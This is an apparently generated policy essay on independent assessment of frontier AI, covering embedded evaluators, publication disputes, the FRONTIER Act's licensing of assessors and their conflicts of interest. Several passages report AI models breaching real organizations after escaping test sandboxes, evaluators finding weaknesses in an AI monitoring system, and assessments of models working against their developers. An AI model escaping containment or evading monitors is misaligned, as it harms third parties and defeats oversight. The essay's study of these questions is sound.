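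In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The terms support his argument because they limit Apollo to four subjects: whether training encouraged a model to work against its developers, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has occurred in internal use and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. A biological danger found by Apollo's researchers would fall outside all four. METR has more freedom at OpenAI and can set its own priorities within the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward.

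Interviews are useful only if employees feel able to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his description. Whoever is right, employees who have watched this dispute may be more careful with an assessor, especially if management arranged the interview.

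### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But on 13 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both been seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. The sources said the companies feared leaks to competitors, and one said the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work.

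Anthropic replied that this was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The replies therefore narrow the accusation but don't refute it.

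Two days after the article, Anthropic set out three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publish without approval and publicly challenge redactions. METR is in the highest tier. New evaluators have to earn these publication rights from the company they are examining.

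Some secrecy is reasonable. A report that explained exactly how to disable Lantern's filters would help attackers, and a competitor could profit from details of how Northwick trained the model. But the assessor's finding may rest on those same details. In November METR published a separate analysis, concluding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details could help others speed up too.

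Evaluators may also hold back without being asked. METR and Redwood stood by their report on the Hugging Face attack and said that the edits they made in response to OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their drafting and redactions reflected a worry that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. That worry is understandable when access is voluntary, and a legal right of access would largely remove it.

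Under an unusual rule in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, Apollo cannot publish what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against rumors, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's warning out of a public report when no document supports it.

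When a government is deciding whether to block a model, what an assessor may tell officials matters more than what it may publish. Officials can read trade secrets in confidence, and they need to see the assessor's evidence as well as its conclusion.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The FRONTIER Act, the US House bill, would replace these private agreements with a license and a legal right of access, but only at the very largest developers. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days after the law passed to write the licensing rules. An organization applying to become an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests and other methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would handle defects, and its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding that the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the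 AI industry.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if its plan turned out to be misleading, if it stopped following the plan in ways that impaired its work, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified proved to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give assessors a strong reason not to overlook defects, but also a reason to report every doubtful one, which could make serious warnings harder to notice.

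Northwick could impose security rules on its IVO only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The auditors who check whether developers follow their own safety plans would be in a weaker position, because a developer could forbid them to take notes or remove documents.

The IVO's right of access covers what it reasonably needs, but the bill doesn't mention model weights, raw reasoning or a version of the model without filters. Northwick might refuse to share the weights, arguing that an assessor could do its work without them. The IVO could record the refusal in its report and refer it to the Attorney General, who could seek a court order and a penalty of up to $1 million a day. That might take months, so the Under Secretary would do well to specify in the licensing rules what access each kind of claim requires.

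The IVO would have to report at least every six months, and could report more often if it thought the risks called for it. Each report would cover the IVO's methods, the weaknesses it found and the remedies it recommended. A senior person at the IVO would have to certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing material. The IVO would send it to Northwick and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Northwick could not hold back a bad report. The Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time to check a finding.

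Within 30 days, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy, with an explanation of any redactions. The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review of a redaction that seemed too broad, but the bill doesn't give the IVO that right. METR has a better position at Anthropic, where it can publicly object to redactions.

### Are there enough assessors?

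There are enough assessors for pilot projects, but probably not for a compulsory system. Apollo's work at OpenAI, which examines one type of misbehavior, will take six people four months. If five developers each needed four teams of that size year-round, they would need 120 specialists. That is far fewer people than a large accounting firm employs, but a lot for a field made up of a handful of small groups.

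A small team can find a serious defect in the areas it examines, and one such defect may be enough to block a model. METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system with only two people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. His criticism is fair if the team is supposed to vouch for the whole company.

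The same few organizations also work for competing companies. METR is embedded at Anthropic and assesses models at OpenAI, so its Anthropic team does not share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. One measure the developers discussed would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but worsen the shortage of evaluators.

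Evaluation is starting to attract funding, with Anthropic and Accenture each expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years, although a field funded by a developer will face questions about its independence. Demand for evaluation may grow faster than the funding. Continuous independent evaluation is among the leading proposals for the new Congress, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are also harder to oversee.

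The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs subcontract to specialists, so an IVO without biologists could hire SecureBio. Congress would also receive an annual report on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and their independence. More assessors would not solve every problem, because a larger team would have waited just as long for the missing transcripts at OpenAI.

### When the test itself does harm

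Assessors can also create the danger they are testing for. In 2026, misconfigured tests by Irregular let AI models reach real companies. To test hacking ability, an assessor needs a model that will attack, often with its filters off. The test also needs a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the attack away from anyone else's systems. If the sandbox is connected to the internet, the model may treat a real company as part of the test.

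Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In one case, a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes the models as having broken out of their sandboxes. The difference in wording affects who should fix the problem. A model that defeats a sound sandbox has shown a dangerous ability, but if someone left the sandbox open, the first failure is human, and whoever set up the test should have caught it.

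A licensing system should therefore examine how assessors run their tests as well as whether they are competent and independent. Someone other than the tester could check the network connections before a hacking test begins. The tester could then monitor the model throughout and report any escape at once. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that supervises the auditors of American public companies. This new body could inspect assessors and revoke the accreditation of careless ones.

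The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include secure sandboxes. But the bill would require developers, not IVOs, to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Read literally, this means an IVO could be sued if a careless test damaged one company's computers, but not if an equally careless test caused a billion-dollar disaster.

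## How independent are assessors from the companies they assess?

Most assessors are only partly independent of the developers whose models they test. METR refuses money from AI companies, for example, but it can't examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Little direct evidence exists on how such ties affect findings about AI. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial of pollution auditors in India. The auditors hid most violations when factories chose and paid them, but reported far more honestly when somebody else chose, paid and checked them.

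### How a developer can influence its assessor

An assessor that depends on a developer's fees may lose income if it reports bad news. METR avoids this by relying on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it declines donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it also takes no payment for its risk assessments. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had still raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR uses large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for a model's use. If Northwick stopped supplying them, METR would have to pay for its tests or run fewer.

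A ban on company money doesn't remove every financial link to a company, because donors can have ties of their own. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. Tallinn has warned about AI risk for many years, so his investment is weak evidence that he wants lenient assessments.

Taxpayers fund UK AISI, and Irregular sells its tests. Faculty's owner, Accenture, formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. This means Accenture earns more when Claude sells well, regardless of what Anthropic pays Faculty.

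Developers usually choose their assessors too. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, says its members use outside assessment "where appropriate". At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report when Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), urged it to request one next time. METR published reviews of two sections that autumn, but a company that decides which sections outsiders review can steer them away from the weakest one.

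Access probably matters more to METR than money. An early statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, described METR's pre-release tests as informal and acknowledged that it had no formal commitments on access. METR now has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but either company could decline to renew. So far Anthropic has tolerated criticism. In May 2026 METR concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk. Anthropic still let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and gave a METR team employee-level access in October. This is encouraging, but the criticism didn't threaten to take a product off the market, and dropping a well-known critic would have looked bad.

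Staff at an assessor who own shares in a company they assess have a financial interest in favorable findings. When the British government chose Ian Hogarth in 2023 to lead the taskforce that became UK AISI, he was an investor in Anthropic. He agreed to give up his holdings in companies building AI models. Amazon had the same conflict of interest as a company because of its stake in Anthropic. Outsiders generally can't check what shares the employees of private assessors own.

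The hope of a future job is harder to detect. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), joined Anthropic in 2025, the year after her institute signed a testing agreement with the company. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job there affected her work at the institute, but research on credit ratings gives some reason for concern. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examines analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to those from other agencies, but did not inflate their ratings of other companies.

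Developers can also control what an assessor publishes, as the dispute over embedded evaluators showed. Epoch AI, a research group, accepted such control when OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. The contract kept Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised the model's score on the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch later said it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open.

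METR has found a partial remedy for cases where the developer decides what to redact. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, it saw the full text and publicly judged the redactions, including whether they fairly balanced the company's interests with the public's. Readers still could not see the redacted passages, but someone outside Anthropic had checked that the redactions were reasonable.

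### The Gujarat trial

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory used to choose and pay the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

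The trial covered 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central pool paid them a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent technical staff then revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

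Staff also made repeat visits to factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual emissions. The auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Careless auditors would have made errors in both directions, so this pattern suggests that they were choosing numbers that put factories within the limit.

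Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Some auditing firms worked at factories with and without the new rules during the same period, and they were more truthful where the new rules applied, so better auditors replacing worse ones can't explain the improvement.

The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut that size would move a factory from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. Honest audits led to these cuts because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity for serious violations.

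Random assignment makes this trial much stronger evidence than a story about one scandal. But the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied the random assignment but left out the repeat measurements might get much less benefit.

It is also uncertain how well the results would carry over to AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a numerical pollution limit, but no measurement can settle whether Lantern's remaining risk is acceptable. Gujarat also had enough auditors to shuffle among hundreds of factories. There is no sign that AI assessors invent results as Gujarat's auditors did. Organizations such as METR depend on a public reputation for honesty, so better rules would probably change their findings less.

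### Boeing's own certifiers

Under American law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can let a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a new aircraft on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to this program, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Boeing paid the employees' salaries and managed their careers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. A US House committee found in 2020 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated too much to Boeing and had not fully understood MCAS. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA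 knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the certifying employees who answered, 39 percent perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. These figures don't prove that pressure caused the crashes, and people who felt pressured may have been more likely to answer. For decades, airlines have also safely flown aircraft that manufacturers' employees helped certify. Brundage and colleagues reasonably conclude that self-certification and excessive deference to a company create dangerous conflicts of interest.

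AI evaluators embedded at a developer work for an outside organization, which puts them in a better position than Boeing's certifiers, whom Boeing itself employed. But six evaluators who share an office with the company's staff for months, and depend on them for information, may also come to see problems as the company does.

### Breast implants and announced inspections

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. European rules required a certificate from an approved private body, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to provide one.

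TÜV Rheinland announced all eight of its visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland mostly checked PIP's design file and quality system. It didn't test implants or examine purchase records, which might have exposed the industrial silicone. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after doctors had reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

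TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too, and the French courts convicted PIP's founder of fraud, so it is unclear how much the fee mattered. An inspector PIP was not paying might also have missed the fraud if they had announced visits and looked only at quality documents. The case is better evidence for making inspections unannounced and wider in scope than for changing who pays. The EU responded by supervising certifiers more strictly and requiring unannounced inspections at least once every five years.

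The victims' lawsuits showed how hard it can be to hold an assessor responsible. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had to inspect without notice, test devices or examine business records only if it had evidence that a device might break the rules. A French appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light.

### What each remedy would fix

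Random assignment stops a developer from choosing a lenient assessor or dropping a strict one, but it works badly if the assessors aren't interchangeable. An official could not sensibly choose at random between SecureBio and Irregular to test whether Lantern helps with pathogens. The draw would have to be among specialists in the subject, and some subjects may have only two or three such groups.

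Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which it suggests the Frontier Model Forum could start. Northwick could then no longer punish an assessor for an unwelcome finding by withholding its fee. But developers share some interests, such as keeping assessments cheap and blocks rare, so the Forum, as their own association, should not decide who gets the money. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* recommends that no single funder be indispensable to an assessor and that companies hold no seats on the assessor's board.

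Rotating assessors limits how close they can become to the companies they assess. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions at supplier factories. Inspectors reported fewer violations if they had inspected the factory before, and also if the supplier rather than the buyer paid. The study was observational, so factories that invited the same inspector back may have differed in other ways. Rotation also loses knowledge. For its May review of Anthropic's report, METR used confidential information from an earlier review, which a new assessor wouldn't have had. Changing the lead assessor every few years would preserve more of that knowledge than changing the whole organization.

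Banning assessors from owning shares in a developer or consulting for it removes incentives that an assessor's pay can't offset. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from selling it other services. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling many of those services to the companies they audit. Even with such bans, an assessor may still want to be hired for next year's audit. Its staff may also hope for a job at the developer, so some proposals add a **cooling-off period**, during which people may not move between assessor and developer.

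Retesting catches dishonesty and carelessness, whatever caused them. Suppose an official rechecks one in five assessments at random, and a recheck always exposes a hidden defect. An assessor that hid a defect in each of ten assessments would have an 89 percent chance of being caught at least once. The developer would need to keep a copy of the exact model the assessor tested, since a later version might behave differently. A retest could not settle an honest disagreement about whether the risk was worth taking.

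Published reports let other experts look for weak reasoning and see whether an assessor ever criticizes its clients. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated version of its May review and explained the differences, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. Readers could see how the company's changes had affected METR's conclusions. Publication is less useful when the decisive evidence is a trade secret or would help an attacker.

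Liability gives an assessor a reason to be careful even when nobody is likely to check its work. But the damages from a catastrophe could far exceed a small nonprofit's assets, and it might be unable to buy insurance. If the threat of lawsuits drove out everyone except large consulting firms, developers would have fewer assessors to choose from, and the public would have fewer independent opinions.

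### How the proposals measure up

The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer from hiring an auditor for its annual compliance audit if either had a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount could depend on the audit's results. The bill doesn't define "financial interest". Accenture's business with Anthropic could disqualify Faculty from auditing Anthropic if the term covers commercial partnerships, but might not if it covers only shares or loans.

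The ban on result-dependent pay would stop Northwick from offering a bonus for a favorable report, but Northwick could still hire a different auditor the next year. The auditor could therefore still have a financial reason to give Northwick the result it preferred. The ban on financial interests applies to the auditing organization and does not expressly cover shares owned by its employees, although the audit report must list their conflicts.

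The bill is less specific about IVOs, the licensed assessors whose findings could lead the Secretary to block a model. The Under Secretary would write the rules on their conflicts of interest and funding, including what they must disclose about their income. An IVO would lose its license if it stopped being independent of the AI industry. But the bill's section on IVOs does not ban pay that depends on the result, and the developer would still choose its own IVO. The Under Secretary should extend the auditors' pay rule to IVOs, because it makes little sense to hold the more powerful assessor to looser terms.

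The Under Secretary's power to order a second assessment resembles the central re-testing in Gujarat, but auditors there knew that a random sample of their readings would routinely be checked. Under the bill, an official would have to decide to order a check, and an IVO might reasonably expect one only after something had gone wrong. A rule requiring random rechecks would be a stronger deterrent.

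Liability would do very little to discipline IVOs, because the bill would shield them from most lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims who sued under the exception for willful misconduct would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to get the case dismissed. An IVO that had met its legal obligations could not be found to have committed willful misconduct. Nobody could recover property losses from an IVO, even one that had deliberately hidden a defect that later caused $5 billion in damage.

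An IVO that knowingly misled the government could lose its license, and lying to federal officials is already a crime. Losing a license would ruin a small firm but might matter much less to a division of a large one. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors, but only those who follow established good practice, and they warn against leaving a gap in liability. Their version seems better because a careless IVO could lose its protection even if no one proved that it had acted willfully.

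They recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and cooling-off periods for moves in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. These proposals cover more of the problem than the bill does. The proposal on payment is the least developed, although the Gujarat results suggest it may be one of the most important.

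The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations that includes METR, has published a voluntary standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside assessments. A shared standard helps assessors refuse bad terms, because it makes it harder for a developer to find a respected competitor who will accept them. But a developer can still hire someone who ignores the standard. The Under Secretary could fix this by writing suitable parts of AEF-1 into the licensing rules.

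The table compares the FRONTIER Act's treatment of its two kinds of assessor with what Brundage and colleagues recommend.

| Remedy | FRONTIER Act: compliance auditors | FRONTIER Act: IVOs | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The developer chooses | The developer chooses among license holders | Standard terms to prevent shopping for auditors |
| Payment | The developer pays; pay may not depend on results | Funding rules left to the Under Secretary | Urgent work on other payment models |
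| Shares and other financial ties | No financial interest between developer and auditor | Conflict rules left to the Under Secretary | Mandatory disclosure |
| Job moves | No cooling-off period | Left to the Under Secretary | Cooling-off periods in both directions |
| Re-testing | No special provision | At the Under Secretary's request | A body to supervise auditors |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summary or redacted report for outsiders |
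| Liability | No special immunity | Immunity for catastrophes, except deaths and serious injuries from willful misconduct | Protection only for auditors who follow good practice |

### Would strict rules exclude the experts?

Critics of strict conflict rules can argue that qualified assessors are scarce, and that an independent assessor is no help if they miss the danger. Suppose only 30 people can judge whether Lantern would help someone design a dangerous pathogen. If 20 of them own shares in a developer or left one within the past two years, a strict rule leaves ten, some of whom will be unavailable.

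This objection is strong against long cooling-off periods. A researcher who would have to stay out of the industry for two years after leaving an assessor might never join one, especially since developers pay so much more. A narrower rule would deter fewer people. It could bar her for a year from working for companies she had assessed, but let her work for others, and the assessor could pay her during that year.

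The scarcity of experts is a weaker objection to a ban on owning shares, because people can sell shares without losing any expertise. Employees of a private developer may find their shares hard to sell, but they could hand them to a trustee or stay out of assessments of that company. Scarcity doesn't justify taking a developer's fees either, since METR has attracted well-known researchers and large donations while refusing company money. But Tech Policy Press cautions that philanthropic funding is unpredictable and too small to support assessment on a larger scale, so an industry of organizations like METR would probably need public money or a compulsory levy.

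An assessor can also use the knowledge of an expert who has a conflict of interest without letting her control the finding. She could explain a technique or suggest an attack, while colleagues with no ties to the developer judged the results and signed the report. The EU bars people with current ties to developers from its scientific panel and still found 60 experts to join. They are part-time advisers, so this doesn't show that Europe could staff full-time assessments under the same rule.

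The Gujarat trial is perhaps the best reply, because the same auditors became more honest. Random rechecks, fees that a developer can't withhold and a right of access that it can't withdraw would exclude no one on the list of 30.

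## What if the assessor holds government contracts?

An assessor that takes no money from AI developers may still depend on government contracts. If a defense department is one of its biggest customers, the assessor has a reason to find what the department wants, which could be a danger that justifies blocking a company the department is in a dispute with, or a clean result for a model the department wants to use. Nobody has shown that an AI assessor changed a finding to please a government customer. But in March 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a security risk on the basis of a memo by the official who was negotiating a contract with the company. One federal court called the label unlawful retaliation, and another upheld a parallel label. The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to be independent of the AI industry but would not restrict their government contracts.

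### An assessor with two customers

Suppose that a company called Calder assesses Northwick's AI model, Lantern, and Northwick pays it $1 million for the assessment. Calder earns $20 million a year, including $8 million, or 40 percent, from testing military software for the Defense Department. The department is furious with Northwick for refusing to let the military use Lantern to choose targets.

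Nobody disputes that Lantern completed the attack on the water utility in two of 20 attempts with its filters on. Calder has to judge whether that makes the risk unacceptable, and an honest assessor could go either way. Calder's managers think that clearing Lantern would raise the chance of losing the firm's $8 million in defense work from 10 percent to 30 percent, which would add $1.6 million to its expected losses. After a harsh finding, Northwick might hire another assessor next year. If the finding made losing Northwick's $1 million fee 50 percentage points more likely, it would add $500,000 to Calder's expected losses. On these figures, Calder would be $1.1 million better off on average with a harsh finding, even though the department has not asked for one.

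Suppose the department wants to start using Lantern soon. With a harsh finding, Calder would risk losing both customers, so clearing Lantern is worth $2.1 million to it. The government's money adds to the developer's when they want the same finding and partly offsets it when they disagree. On these numbers, Calder has a stronger incentive to clear a dangerous model than to block one for political reasons, though a political block would attract more attention.

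The numbers are invented, and Calder would also lose business if people stopped trusting it. But there is evidence that companies react to the government's displeasure. After the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, more than 100 of its business customers contacted it to express doubts and fears, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). One partner switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. These companies were customers, not assessors, and some were responding to explicit government orders, so their behavior is only indirect evidence of what Calder would do.

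### The conflict rules for government contractors

US procurement law has dealt with conflicted contractors for decades. The main rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* (edition effective 13 March 2026). Lawyers usually divide these conflicts into three types that developed through case law, as Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* explains.

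**Unequal access to information** means a contractor has learned something through government work that gives it an unfair advantage in a later competition. If CAISI hired Calder to test Lantern, Calder would learn how Northwick's filters work. Calder could then join a rival developer's bid for a military contract, knowing where Northwick's product was weakest.

**Biased ground rules** are a risk when a contractor helps write the requirements for a competition it may enter. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could publish methods for judging catastrophic risk. If her department paid Calder to draft them, Calder could favor methods that only its software can carry out. It could also please its defense customer by treating a model's refusal of military orders as a safety fault.

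**Impaired objectivity** means that a contractor's judgment on one job could affect its interests elsewhere. The standard example is a company evaluating its own products for the government. Calder's defense income creates a similar problem, but the rules fit it badly because they are meant to protect the government from slanted advice, and here the government's own money causes the slant.

The rules also apply only to the government's contracts. Under the FRONTIER Act, Northwick would hire the IVO, so no contracting officer would have to examine that arrangement. An officer renewing Calder's defense contract might ask about its work for Northwick, but would probably worry that Calder was too friendly to the developer. The head of an agency can also waive the conflict rules if applying them would not be in the government's interest, and in Calder's case that decision would fall to the department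 whose influence was the problem.

The government has been trying to modernize these rules since 2011. It withdrew its first proposal ten years later and published another in the Federal Register (2025). The new proposal would create a subpart on organizational conflicts and, as Fox Rothschild notes, finally define the three types. According to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*, the Trump administration then began rewriting the whole regulation but left the conflict proposal to a separate process.

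The government published the first 12 proposed rules for the rewrite in June 2026, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) describes how agencies have been applying the rewrite through formal departures from the official text while the rulemaking continues. Calder's lawyers would therefore need to check each agency's version as well as the official one.

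### What the FRONTIER Act leaves out

The independence tests in the US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act cover only an IVO's ties to the AI industry, so Calder could earn all its other income from the Defense Department and still pass.

The bill gives the Under Secretary for AI Security a way to address the problem. Her rules on funding disclosure would reveal Calder's $8 million, and Calder's lead assessor would have to certify that the company had no conflicts of interest, as defined by regulation. The Under Secretary could include government contracts in that definition, but the bill doesn't require her to, and she would work for the Secretary who signs the blocks. Congress would do better to put that requirement in the law.

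The licensing rules could also make assessors reluctant to contradict the Secretary. Suppose Calder clears Lantern, and the Secretary then blocks Lantern as an imminent danger. Her finding would be strong evidence that Calder was wrong, and Calder could lose its license. The bill has no comparable penalty for an honest false alarm, so a cautious IVO would want to know what the Secretary thought before it cleared anything. Expert panels could advise on revoking licenses, which might help if their members did not depend on the department, but the bill leaves the panels' formation to regulation.

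The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the Defense Department wanted to build Lantern into a weapons system, the danger from that use would not count as long as the use was lawful, and an IVO would have no duty to refer it to the Secretary. The bill therefore offers little protection when the government is eager to buy Lantern, which is when Calder has the strongest incentive to clear it.

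### Assessors with government ties

The Atlantic Council's proposal to require a written CAISI finding before any restriction would at least produce reasons that others could check. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so as a check on the Secretary of Commerce, the finding would depend on the Secretary's own staff. A CAISI scientist who thought a block was unjustified would have to contradict the head of the department.

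Moving the work to another part of the government would create different conflicts. Citing the New York Times, Hatheway wrote that in early May 2026 the White House was considering having the National Security Agency (NSA), the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence oversee a review of new models. She objected that a review run by intelligence officials and influenced by industry would be no better than leaving the decision to company executives. The American AI Security Act would make the NSA the reviewer.

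The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos by about April, according to news reports cited by the California court. The department was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. The NSA would therefore have reasons to go easy on Anthropic as a user of its models, and to be hard on it as part of the department. Excluding the NSA altogether would still be a mistake, because it has classified knowledge of cyberattacks that no private assessor can match. It could supply tests and intelligence while someone else made the finding.

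Several private assessors also have government ties. In 2023 the British taskforce that became UK AISI listed METR (then called ARC Evals), Apollo Research and Faculty among its partners. Faculty's owner, Accenture, is a large US federal contractor and earned about 8 percent of its worldwide revenue from federal work in its 2024 financial year. That share is far below Calder's 40 percent, but it is still a large sum. Outsiders would struggle to calculate this share for most private assessors, because public spending records list individual contracts but omit classified ones and don't give a contractor's total income.

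A government can also influence findings by controlling who may assess a company. In February the Pentagon banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. A judge suspended the ban a month later. If the ban had stayed in effect, Accenture would probably have had to choose between its defense contracts and the evaluation work that Faculty began at Anthropic in September.

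### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic had been a trusted supplier. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

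On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions, on the grounds that the company was essential to national security. That claim is hard to reconcile with designating the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused. Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February and made it formal on 3 March.

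The whole written case for the risk was a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. It was written by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had been negotiating with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

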